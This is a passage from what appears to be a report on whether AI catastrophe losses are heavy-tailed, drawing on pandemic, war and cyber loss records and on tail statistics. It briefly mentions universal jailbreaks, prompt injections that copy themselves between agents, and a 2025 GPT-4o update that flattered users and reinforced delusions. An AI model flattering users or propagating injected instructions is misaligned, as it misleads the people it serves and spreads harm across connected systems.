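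Nobody has shown that AI losses follow a formula like this. Perrier says it is still debated which quantity is the control parameter, so m, p and the density at the threshold are also unknown.

### Shared failure

There is much better evidence that AI systems share points of failure. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build their own products on. The paper calls this and similar dependencies "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions".

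If 10,000 deployments each have a 0.001 chance of failing this year, the expected number of failures is 10 whether or not they fail together, but the spread around 10 is much larger if they do. The middle row of this table assumes that three providers each serve 2,667 deployments, which all fail whenever their provider does, and that the other 1,999 fail independently.

| | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
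|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 3 | negligible |
| Three providers with 80% | 10 | 146 | 0.3% |
| All fail together | 10 | 316 | 0.1% |

Even a weak link matters. If every pair of deployments has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of deployments and p is here each one's chance of failing. With n = 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 raises the variance about a hundredfold and the standard deviation from 3 to 32.

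None of this produces a power law. The number of failures cannot exceed 10,000, so all its moments are finite. The distribution also doesn't resemble a Pareto distribution below that limit. In the three-provider example, the chance of losing at least 2,667 deployments is 0.3%, but the chance of losing twice as many is about 3 in a million, because two providers would have to fail independently in the same year.

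Heavy-tailed losses from each failure don't change this conclusion. Let X be the loss from one deployment, with tail index α. The total of n such losses is at least as large as any one of them, and it can exceed x only if at least one of them exceeds x/n. So

P(X > x) ≤ P(total > x) ≤ n · P(X > x/n).

Both limits fall as x^(−α), so the total has the same tail index as a single loss, however strongly the losses depend on one another. If α is 1.5, a very large total is 100 times more likely when all 10,000 losses move together than when they are independent, but the index is 1.5 in both cases.

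Concentration could produce a power law in losses if the number of deployments sharing a fault followed a power law. Suppose faults strike software components at random and the number of users per component follows a Pareto distribution, so that a few components have vastly more users than the rest. The number of failures per fault would then also follow a Pareto distribution, up to the total number of deployments. Testing this would require data on how many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) rely on each model, cloud host and tool, and Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically collects this data. They also make the weaker claim that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control the largest ones.

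They also describe two limits on shared failures. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A fault in one model should therefore disable fewer deployments than the provider's market share suggests. Neither would help much against a court ruling that makes every deployer liable at once, or against a weakness common to all the models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on every provider's systems. Researchers have demonstrated universal attacks, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss.

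A shared failure can happen without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. Every product built on the updated model would have changed in the same way.

The strength of the dependence is hard to estimate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts the failure of a foundation model with hurricanes and pandemics, which have an outside trigger and cause damage that rises with something measurable, such as a storm's wind speed. Modelers can therefore study intensity and damage separately for those perils, but a faulty model update has no comparable measure of intensity.

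Insurers often represent dependence with copulas, functions that join separate loss distributions into a joint one without altering any of them. The choice of copula has its largest effect on extreme losses. When one company has an extreme loss, a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 implies that the chance of another company also having one falls to zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. With a Student-t copula that has the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, that chance levels off at about 25%. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that there are too few records of AI catastrophes to fit this tail dependence directly. The only alternative it gives is to borrow an estimate from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers or faulty model releases.

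### Cascades

Failures can also spread from one system to another. Suppose that each failure directly triggers r further failures on average. The expected size of the whole cascade, including the first failure, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), for r below 1.

In the standard model, each failure directly causes a Poisson-distributed number of further failures, with mean r. The mean and standard deviation of cascade size are both 2 when r = 0.5, but they rise to 10 and 30 when r = 0.9, and to 100 and about 1,000 when r = 0.99. At r = 1, the mean is infinite, and the probability that a cascade exceeds s failures falls only as s^(−½), a tail index of ½. When r is below 1, cascade sizes follow that power law only up to roughly 2/(1 − r)² failures, which is about 200 for r = 0.9 and 20,000 for r = 0.99. Beyond that size, the probability falls exponentially.

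A cascade therefore has a true power-law tail only when r is exactly 1. Uncertainty about r can have a similar effect, though. The formula 1/(1 − r) diverges in the same way as the climate formula 1.2/(1 − g), so if the density of r remains positive all the way up to 1, the average cascade size is infinite. (In practice the number of connected systems sets a limit.)

In self-exciting models, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as when the first successful use of an exploit encourages others to copy it. If each event triggers r more on average, the sizes of bursts follow the same distribution as the sizes of cascades.

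Failures could spread among AI agents in several ways. Researchers have built prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads) that copy themselves from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues also compare agents that react to one another with bank runs and with the trading algorithms behind stock market flash crashes, but they think it is too early to estimate how often such cascades will happen or how severe they will be. The examples so far have been brief and not caused catastrophic losses, and nobody has estimated r for AI agents.

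### Unknown parameters

Statistical uncertainty can produce a heavy tail even when the true distribution has a thin one. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. An analyst sees n observations with average x̄ and sample standard deviation s, and wants to forecast the next one.

If σ were known, the forecast would be a normal distribution centered on x̄ with variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The extra 1/n allows for the error in x̄. Since σ is unknown, the analyst needs a prior for it. The standard uninformative prior treats all values of μ, and all values of ln σ, as equally plausible, so that the answer doesn't depend on the units of measurement. After the data, (n − 1)s²/σ² then follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Averaging the normal forecast over all possible values of σ gives

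next observation = x̄ + s · √(1 + 1/n) · T,

where T follows a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

A Student-t distribution has a Pareto-type tail whose index equals its degrees of freedom. The tail is heavy because σ is uncertain. However small s is, σ could be much larger, and the probability that it exceeds a large multiple z of s falls only as z^(−(n−1)). With three observations, the forecast has two degrees of freedom and infinite variance. With two observations, its mean is also undefined.

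The effect on the probability of extreme outcomes is large. If three observations average 0 and have a sample standard deviation of 1, the forecast gives about a 1 in 150 chance that the next one exceeds 10. An analyst who assumed μ = 0 and σ = 1 would put that chance at about 1 in 10²³. With 30 observations and the same sample mean and standard deviation, the forecast probability falls to roughly 1 in 20 billion.

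The Student-t tail thins as data accumulate, so by itself it is a problem only for very small samples. The problem is much worse when the bell curve describes the logarithm of the loss. Such a log-normal loss has finite moments of every order if μ and σ are known. If they are unknown, the forecast for the logarithm is a Student-t distribution, and the probability that the loss exceeds x falls only as a power of ln x, more slowly than any negative power of x. The forecast mean is then infinite for any finite number of observations.

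Suppose an insurer has recorded ten losses with a geometric mean of $1 million, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2. If the insurer treats these figures as exact and fits a log-normal distribution, the mean loss is $7.4 million, but the mean becomes infinite if it uses the standard prior to account for uncertainty in the figures.

These results describe what an analyst can justifiably predict, and the losses themselves may still have a thin tail. With no AI catastrophes on record, the forecast depends entirely on the prior. If the prior density of σ falls as σ^(−k) for large σ, the forecast has a tail index of k − 1. Setting k = 2 gives an infinite mean and k = 4 gives a finite variance, and there are no past losses to help choose between them.

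### The dismal theorem

Weitzman used these results in an argument about climate policy that he named the dismal theorem. His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries ahead. Consumption, meaning everything people have to live on, is 1 today and C in the future, where C is measured after the damage from climate change. The logarithm of C is random, with an unknown scale s.

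People in the model value an extra unit of consumption at C^(−γ), where C is their consumption and γ measures their aversion to risk. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to people living on 1% of today's consumption as it is to people today. The amount people would give up now for one guaranteed unit in the future is proportional to the average of C^(−γ) over future consumption. That average is finite if ln C follows a normal distribution with known parameters, but infinite if the scale is unknown and the forecast for ln C follows a Student-t distribution.

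In the proof, the probability density of the scale s falls as s^(−(n+k)) after n observations, given a prior proportional to s^(−k). For bad outcomes, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with s. Exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline of any power, so no finite number of observations makes the average converge. The result doesn't depend on the bell curve, and it holds even if ln C has a limited range for any given s, because a larger s widens that range.

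Weitzman gets finite numbers by setting a floor under consumption and linking it to what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If γ = 2 and the value placed on survival is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Under his theorem, the amount people would give up for a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows, whatever the number of observations.

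The infinity here comes from how people value losses, since nobody can lose more than 100% of their consumption. An insurer pays claims in dollars and does not weight them by C^(−γ), so the log-normal example is a closer comparison, because its expected loss is infinite in money.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) sets out the objections in detail. The first concerns the value people place on an extra unit of consumption when they have almost none. If that value is unlimited, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves that way. Any upper limit on the value makes its average finite,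 however heavy the tail.

Nordhaus also showed that a heavy tail alone does not make the average of C^(−γ) infinite. If 1/C has a Pareto tail, the average is finite whenever the tail index is above γ. He measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The estimated index was 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%, and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. From an index of 3, he concluded that the average would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered implausibly high. The correct threshold is 3, because his condition applies to the density of C, whose exponent is one lower than the index he measured. His estimates still imply a finite average at the common value of γ = 2, but only narrowly for the worst declines, where the index of 2.4 has a standard error of 0.75.

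Nordhaus's third objection is that scientists know some physics, so they have more to go on than a sample and an uninformative prior. He used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12 °C, and cited a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a firm upper limit removes the infinite expected loss. He added that an infinite expected loss gives no guidance if no available policy would prevent the worst outcomes.

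In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) agreed that limits on losses, utility or priors remove the infinity, but said that the remaining finite number depends heavily on how the analyst cuts off the tail. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so their results depended on it too.

The ten log-normal losses support Weitzman on this point. With the same data and prior, the forecast mean is $16 million if the largest possible loss is $1 billion, $135 million if it is $1 trillion, and about $1 billion if it is $100 trillion.

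Weitzman made an exception for cases in which strong prior knowledge, rather than an arbitrary cap, limits the total damage. Payout limits do this in Gen Re's example of the poisoned coding assistant. The only certain limits on the total harm from an AI catastrophe are the world's wealth and population, which are so high that the mean still depends on the tail.

Of these arguments, only parameter uncertainty produces a heavy tail without assuming anything about how AI systems fail, and that tail is in the forecast, not in the losses. A threshold where losses diverge, or cascades with r very close to 1, would make the losses themselves heavy-tailed (at least up to some physical limit), but no evidence yet shows that AI systems have either. Provider concentration is well documented and makes very large losses more likely, but it doesn't determine the tail index. Heavy-tailed AI losses are therefore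 plausible in theory, but estimates of how heavy the tail is have to come from data on other catastrophes.

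## Records of pandemics and wars

Pandemics and wars have some of the longest loss records of any catastrophes, with death tolls going back about 2,000 years. They also resemble two kinds of AI catastrophe that Carpenter and colleagues list: the release of new pathogens and military escalation. An AI-enabled pandemic or war may not have the same tail as past ones, but the old records show how much can be learned about a mean from a long history. Most of the tails that statisticians have fitted to these records imply an infinite mean, which is impossible for deaths, and the dispute is over what should replace it.

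### The pandemic record

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all the deaths on the list. Together with the plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu, it accounts for almost three-quarters.

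Many of the death tolls are rough estimates. Figures for the Black Death range from 75 million to 200 million, and the list uses the midpoint. COVID-19 appears with only 133,500 deaths because the data stop in April 2020. Reported deaths have since passed 7 million.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the peaks-over-threshold method to the 25 epidemics that killed at least 200,000 people. They estimated a shape parameter ξ of 1.62, equivalent to a tail index α of 0.62, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. The standard error of ξ is 0.52, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.6. At the lower end, the mean is finite and only the variance is infinite. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data might point to a finite mean, but argue that the variance would still be infinite and the sample average still unreliable. They prefer the infinite mean because the maximum-to-sum test and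 the Hill estimator also suggest one.

They also checked whether errors in the death tolls could explain the result. In 10,000 altered copies of the data, each toll varied at random by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1 every time. Removing between one and seven epidemics at random led to the same conclusion. The estimates from the altered tolls had a standard deviation of 0.10, about a fifth of the standard error, so the small number of large epidemics is a bigger problem than errors of that size. (Estimates for the Black Death differ from the midpoint by up to 45%, though.)

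A second record, which starts in 1600 and so excludes the Black Death and ancient plagues, gives a similar tail. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) measures an epidemic's intensity by deaths per year as a share of world population, and fits a tail with an α of 0.71. It also finds that the number of epidemics per year has varied ninefold since 1600, with systematic trends. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu has ranged from 0.11% to 0.89%, and is now near the bottom of that range. A compound Poisson model with a constant rate λ would therefore misdescribe pandemics even if it had the right severity distribution.

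### The limit on deaths and the dual distribution

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive. If H is the world's population, about 7.7 billion in 2020, then the mean death toll is at most H, the second moment is at most H², and all other moments are finite. Cirillo and Taleb accept this objection and call the infinite mean only apparent. But the largest recorded toll is less than 2% of H, so the data look the same as they would if there were no limit.

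Their solution is the dual distribution, a three-step method for any loss with a distant upper limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) set it out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*.

The first step transforms the data to remove the limit. If Y is a death toll and L is the smallest toll of interest, the dual value is

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

A toll of L stays at L. As Y approaches H, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity and Z grows without limit. Tolls far below H hardly change:

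| Deaths (Y) | Dual value (Z) |
|---|---|
| 137.5 million (the Black Death) | 138.7 million |
| 1 billion | 1.07 billion |
| 7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| 7.699 billion | 69 billion |

The second step fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z above a threshold u. An estimate of ξ above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is possible for Z because it has no upper limit. The figure of 1.62 comes from this fit, although fitting the original tolls would give almost the same number.

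The third step converts the fitted distribution back into deaths, using

Y = H − (H − L) · e^(−(Z − L)/H),

and takes the average of Y. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data. A mean is a sum of exceedance probabilities, and the conversion multiplies each of them by roughly e^(−Z/H). This factor is close to 1 for tolls well below a billion and close to zero once Z is several times H, so the sum converges. With α = 1/ξ and a fitted scale of β, the mean toll of epidemics above the threshold is

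u + (H − u) · e^c · c^α · Γ(1 − α, c), where c = αβ/H

and Γ(s, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from c to infinity.

Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. Including the smaller epidemics, they get an overall mean of 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

Their own fit implies much higher figures. They estimated β at 1.17 million, but the formula gives 20.1 million only with a scale of 0.21 million, which is β multiplied by (25/72)^ξ. That smaller scale describes all 72 epidemics, so 20.1 million is roughly the overall mean, and multiplying it by 25/72 to get 7 million applies the same correction twice. With β itself, the formula gives means of about 57 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold and about 20 million for all epidemics, both around four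 times the sample averages.

### Corral's objections

Corral first questioned the power law, because a log-normal fits the epidemic death tolls about as well as a power law with α near 0.34. The Hill estimator gives that value for the 43 epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people, and about 0.5 for the 20 largest. The rise may be a sign of a log-normal, but it could also be chance in samples this small.

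Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, then objected to the dual distribution. Many functions leave small death tolls almost unchanged and send H to infinity, and nothing about epidemics is a reason to prefer the one that Cirillo and Taleb chose. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, calculated how much the choice of function changes the mean. Corral calculated the means below for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, assuming a world population of 8 billion and a Pareto tail with α = 0.62 up to the point where the limit starts to take effect.

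| How the tail ends | Mean deaths |
|---|---|
| Dual transformation | 26.5 million |
| Two other transformations from the same family | 3.9 million and 20.7 million |
| Sharp cutoff at 8 billion | 18.3 million |
| All tolls above 8 billion moved to exactly 8 billion | 29.9 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Exponential decline on a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
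| Exponential decline on a scale of 8 billion | 16.3 million |
| Average of the recorded tolls | 14.0 million |

The highest calculated mean is 11 times the lowest, although the tail index is the same throughout.

The dual transformation gives a high mean because it makes near-extinction surprisingly likely. Its probability density grows roughly as 1/(H − Y) as the death toll Y approaches the limit H, the entire world population. With Corral's inputs, about 1 in 1,800 epidemics above the threshold would kill at least 99% of humanity, and those epidemics alone would add about 4.5 million to the mean. Corral calls this unphysical because there is no reason to think an epidemic that kills most people would go on to kill nearly everyone.

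Taleb and Cirillo had already defended their method against simple truncation in 2015. They argued that a sharp cutoff makes the density drop unrealistically at the limit, whereas a smooth transformation lets the analyst use extreme value theory. They also wrote that truncation would give a higher mean than their method, particularly for α below 1. Corral found that truncation gives a lower mean, and algebra confirms this for a Pareto tail with a distant limit and α below 1. In that case, the mean from Taleb and Cirillo's method, called the dual mean, is Γ(2 − α)/α times the truncated mean, or about 1.4 times when α = 0.62.

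Corral prefers to derive the tail's cutoff from how epidemics spread. In standard statistical-physics models of spreading, even the largest outbreaks may reach only a small part of the population. On a branching tree, for example, the size of the largest outbreaks at the critical point grows as the square of the tree's depth, while the population grows exponentially with depth. The real cutoff could therefore be far below 8 billion. The mean grows as the cutoff to the power 1 − α, so with α = 0.62, lowering the cutoff tenfold divides the mean by about 2.4. Finding the cutoff empirically would require knowing where people died, and the historical record has only totals.

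The totals are not enough to determine which version of the tail is right. Most of Corral's alternatives are nearly identical up to about a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. A 95% chance would require roughly 16,000 epidemics. The versions with an exponential decline diverge at a slightly lower death toll, but it is still too high to distinguish them with 72 epidemics. In the 2020 note, Corral concluded that the sample moments are "ill-defined" and that analysts should use other measures of risk, but he did not name any.

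This objection is stronger than the one about the log-normal because it applies even if Cirillo and Taleb are right about the power law. It also applies to the corrected figure of 57 million, which depends on the same assumption about how the tail ends. Cirillo and Taleb are right that the sample average is a poor guide to the mean, but their shadow mean is no better supported.

### Deaths in war

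There are more data on wars than on pandemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including some mass killings by dictatorships. From the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval, about 1.26 to 1.74, excludes a finite mean (ξ below 1), unlike the interval for pandemics. The estimate of ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5% of 100,000 random resamples of the data.

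The narrow interval depends on treating 59% of the recorded conflicts as part of the tail. A threshold that low may bias the estimate, and the resampling would not reveal that bias.

Cirillo and Taleb also scaled each toll up to the world population of 2015. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed an estimated 38 million people, or 19% of humanity at the time, which is equivalent to about 1.35 billion people in 2015. Rescaling barely changed ξ, which came to 1.59. For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million and a sample mean of 17.7 million. (Their formula and published parameters give about 30 million.)

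*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses a shorter and more consistent record of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset gives the exponent of the density as 1.53, so α is 0.53 and the mean is again infinite if the power law continues forever. Clauset does not rescale the tolls for population, arguing that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to it.

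All these fits to pandemics and wars put α between about 0.3 and 0.7. The two war records overlap, and so do the two pandemic records, so the agreement between the fits is weaker evidence than it would be if the records were independent.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that war sizes have a heavy tail because of how wars escalate. The study divided each year's battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 by the previous year's. In civil wars, deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold, or even a hundredfold, as to fall by the same factor. These changes multiply, so two tenfold increases in a row make the fighting 100 times deadlier. A simulation based on these changes reproduced the range of war sizes, while versions without escalation produced too few large wars.

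Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. This may explain why so few civil wars reach the sizes of the largest interstate wars. However, the evidence on interstate wars is limited to 97 yearly changes from 18 wars. If the two kinds do have different tails, an estimate from a record that combines them, like Cirillo and Taleb's, may not fit either.

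### Whether war has become less severe

Records of old wars help estimate today's mean only if the process that produces wars has not changed much. Many scholars believe it changed after the Second World War, and call the period since then the long peace.

Clauset tested whether chance could explain the long peace after the Second World War. He counted large wars, defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories, keeping the dates of all 95 wars and drawing their sizes at random from the recorded sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the long peace, so chance alone could easily explain it. If large wars continue at the slower rate, the difference will take about 100 years from 2003 to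 become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all, it would become significant only a few decades sooner.

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from the gaps between wars. Conflicts with more than 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Six or seven decades without such a conflict is therefore weak evidence that they have become rarer.

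These results do not show that the risk has stayed the same. Cirillo and Taleb say their data support neither view, and Clauset says his test rules out only a dramatic shift, because 95 wars give it little power to detect a smaller one. A quiet period does count against the highest possible rates, as the rule of three shows, so *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, goes too far in saying that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

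The tests also depend on how wars are spaced. Cirillo and Taleb, and Clauset in his projections, assume that wars arrive at a constant average rate. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reports that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law. Long gaps would then be more common than a constant rate implies, and convincing evidence of a change could take longer than Clauset's 100 years. His finding about the long peace depends less on this assumption, because those simulations keep the actual dates.

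### How well the records determine the mean

The pandemic record is long enough to rule out a thin tail. If deaths per epidemic followed an exponential distribution with the same average as the record, 4.9 million, the chance that a given epidemic would kill as many people as the Black Death would be less than one in a trillion.

It also puts limits on quantiles without any assumption about the tail. If the 72 epidemics are independent draws from one distribution, the median toll is between 24,000 and 150,000 with about 95% confidence, and the 90th percentile is between 1.5 million and 58.5 million. (Small epidemics that historians never recorded would lower both.)

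The mean is much less certain. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, estimates range from Corral's 2.7 million to the 57 million implied by Cirillo and Taleb's fit. The historical record does not rule out a mean outside that range, because the mean depends on the probability of epidemics far larger than any in history.

More years of data would help only slowly. If the estimate of ξ stayed at 1.62, ruling out a value of 1 with 95% confidence would take about 68 epidemics above the threshold, instead of the current 25. About 13 have occurred since 1800, including COVID-19, so at that pace the other 43 would take around 700 years. Even then, the data would probably include no epidemic large enough to show where the tail ends.

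## Records of cyber, operational and accident losses

Cyberattacks, banking errors and industrial accidents resemble many AI failures more closely than plagues and wars do, and companies have recorded dollar losses for thousands of these events. Most published tail indices for these losses fall between 0.4 and 1.3. The mean becomes infinite at 1, and different studies of the same hazard often give estimates on opposite sides of that threshold.

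### Cyber losses

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compares three databases. Advisen, a commercial database compiled from public sources such as regulators' websites and court records, lists more than 110,000 incidents but gives a financial loss for only 5,789 of the incidents since 2001. SAS OpRisk covers publicly reported business losses above $100,000, and a text search of it found 2,123 cyber events since 2001. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, counts breached records instead of dollars.

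To estimate the tail index α, they ranked the tail losses from largest to smallest and fitted the line

ln(rank − ½) = a − α · ln(loss).

In their simulations, this regression was less biased than the Hill estimator, which gave estimates that were too low when automatic rules chose the threshold. The regression has a larger standard error, about α√(2/k) for k tail losses.

| Type of loss | Losses in the record | Losses in the tail | α (95% interval) |
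|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber events, Advisen | 2,476 | 87 | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Negligent cyber events, Advisen | 357 | 34 | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| Malicious cyber events, SAS | 1,451 | 67 | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) |
| Negligent cyber events, SAS | 516 | 43 | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| Malicious non-cyber events, SAS | 5,736 | 127 | 1.05 (0.79–1.30) |
| Negligent non-cyber events, SAS | 12,551 | 353 | 1.11 (0.95–1.28) |
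| Records breached by malice, Clearinghouse | 2,011 | 572 | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) |
| Records breached by negligence, Clearinghouse | 1,553 | 1,218 | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases. The counts of breached records support this conclusion, although the estimate in the last row counts 78% of the data as tail. The dollar losses are much less clear, because three of the four intervals for α in cyber events include 1. This method would need about 8,000 tail losses to distinguish an α of 0.97 from 1, and the SAS data on malicious events have 67. Changing the threshold can also move an estimate across 1. For negligent non-cyber losses, α is 1.11 with 353 losses in the tail and 0.98 with 1,179.

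The same breaches can have different tail indices when measured in records and in dollars. If the cost of a breach grew as the square root of the number of records, an index of 0.45 for records would become 0.9 for dollars. An analyst who applies a tail index from cyber data to AI losses has to check whether it was estimated from records or dollars.

*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also points to an infinite mean for dollar losses. It used losses from 2008 to 2020 and found Hill estimates below 1 across business sectors and types of cyber risk.

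Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used complaints victims filed over almost four years to April 2019 with France's Gendarmerie, a police force that serves rural areas and the outskirts of towns. Of these complaints, 60,985 reported a financial loss. Their algorithm fits a log-normal distribution to ordinary losses and a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest, and chooses the threshold between them as part of the fit. The fit put the threshold at about €10,000 and α at 1.24, which means a finite mean and an infinite variance. When they refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, the 95% range for α was only 1.21 to 1.26.

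That range leaves out the uncertainty about which method to use. With the same losses and threshold, the Hill estimator gave a shape parameter ξ of 0.962, or an α of 1.04. The interval Dacorogna and colleagues publish for this ξ, 0.55 to 1.37, includes values of 1 and above, for which the mean is infinite. But their own formula, applied to the 2,994 losses they count above the threshold, gives a much narrower interval of about 0.93 to 1.00. They prefer an α of 1.24 because that fit follows the very largest losses best. It implies an average of €53,000 for losses above €10,000, while the Hill estimate implies €263,000.

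### Why the cyber studies disagree

The French complaints come from individuals and from businesses outside the big cities, while the SAS data exclude every loss below $100,000. The two records therefore cover different victims and different parts of the loss distribution.

Selective reporting can also bias estimates of the tail index. Suppose losses have a true tail index of α and the chance that a loss x becomes public grows as x^b. The density of published losses is then proportional to x^(−α−1) · x^b, so their tail index is α − b. If a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to become public, b is about 0.3, and losses with a true index of 1.2 have an index of about 0.9 in the published data.

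Eling and colleagues looked for this bias using US laws that require companies to disclose data breaches. If companies had previously disclosed mainly their worst breaches, recorded losses should have become smaller once disclosure was compulsory. They compared the six months before and after each state's law took effect and mostly found no significant change. But a state needed only ten incidents in each period to be included in the test, and the laws cover only personal data, so the test could easily have missed a bias large enough to move α across 1.

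The losses may also have changed over time. After correcting for reporting delays, Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents have grown exponentially for two decades. Incidents enter Advisen an average of 836 days after someone first notices them. The trend in severity is unclear. Malicious losses in Advisen became larger after 2018, but SAS shows no change after 2003. The 2022 version of *Time dynamics of cyber risk* had reported a shift toward smaller losses. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) likewise found that incidents tended to become less extreme. It measured 60,767 incidents by the hours staff spent responding, and the 100 largest took 25% of the total. Under an exact Pareto distribution, that share implies an α of about 1.3.

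Most of these figures describe the loss to one organization, but a fault in a widely used AI model could hit thousands at once. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 to identify events that each hit several companies. It finds four cyber catastrophes and more than 150 smaller events, and assumes that both come from one distribution. If they do, the smaller events are evidence about the catastrophes, but four catastrophes are too few to check the assumption in the far tail.

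### Banks, nuclear plants and storms

Banks keep records of operational losses, which come from failed processes, fraud and system errors. Chen and Wang report that Moscadelli (2004) found tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight business lines in data from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Six were below 1, but only two of them significantly so. Non-cyber losses in the SAS database have similar indices, which barely differ from those for its cyber events.

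Company size may explain why such different causes produce similar tails. Chen and Wang note that company sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1. If an incident destroys a random fraction of a company's value, independent of the company's size, the losses have the same index as the sizes, whatever caused the incident. Losses from AI failures inside companies would then have an index near 1 too. The argument would not extend to an engineered pathogen or a collapsed power grid, where the damage depends on much more than the size of one company.

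Nuclear accidents have a heavier tail. Chen and Wang cite an index of 0.6 to 0.7 from Hofert and Wüthrich (2012), and similar results from Sornette and colleagues (2013). Showing that a mean is infinite takes less data when the tail is this heavy. By the Hill formula, 14 tail losses are enough to rule out an index of 1 when the estimate is 0.65, if those losses already follow the Pareto formula.

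*An imperfect storm* (Conte and Kelly, 2018) rejected a thin tail for hurricane damage in the United States at the 95% confidence level, even after adjusting for inflation and for growth in population and income. By contrast with the losses above, its estimates imply a finite mean, though still an infinite variance, which puts α between 1 and 2. For climate extremes more broadly, *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimated ξ at 0.40 for economic losses (95% interval 0.17 to 0.68) and 0.49 for deaths (0.17 to 0.91). Both intervals exclude an infinite mean but leave open whether the variance is finite.

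Estimates of the tail index differ even for wind damage. Chen and Wang cite Rizzo (2009), who found an index of around 0.7 for some wind catastrophes, which would make the mean infinite. For earthquake losses they cite a range of 0.6 to 1.5.

### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using such records to model AI risk until enough AI data exist. An analyst adapts a distribution fitted to a similar process without AI. Perrier calls the result a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to build one.

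The first adds a heavy tail by judgment. Suppose an AI-driven robot takes over picking items in a warehouse, and the analyst already has a distribution for the picking times of older machines. Call a time from that distribution T₀. The robot's time T is T₀ with probability 1 − ε. With a small probability ε it is instead an extreme value Z, drawn from a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter ξ. So

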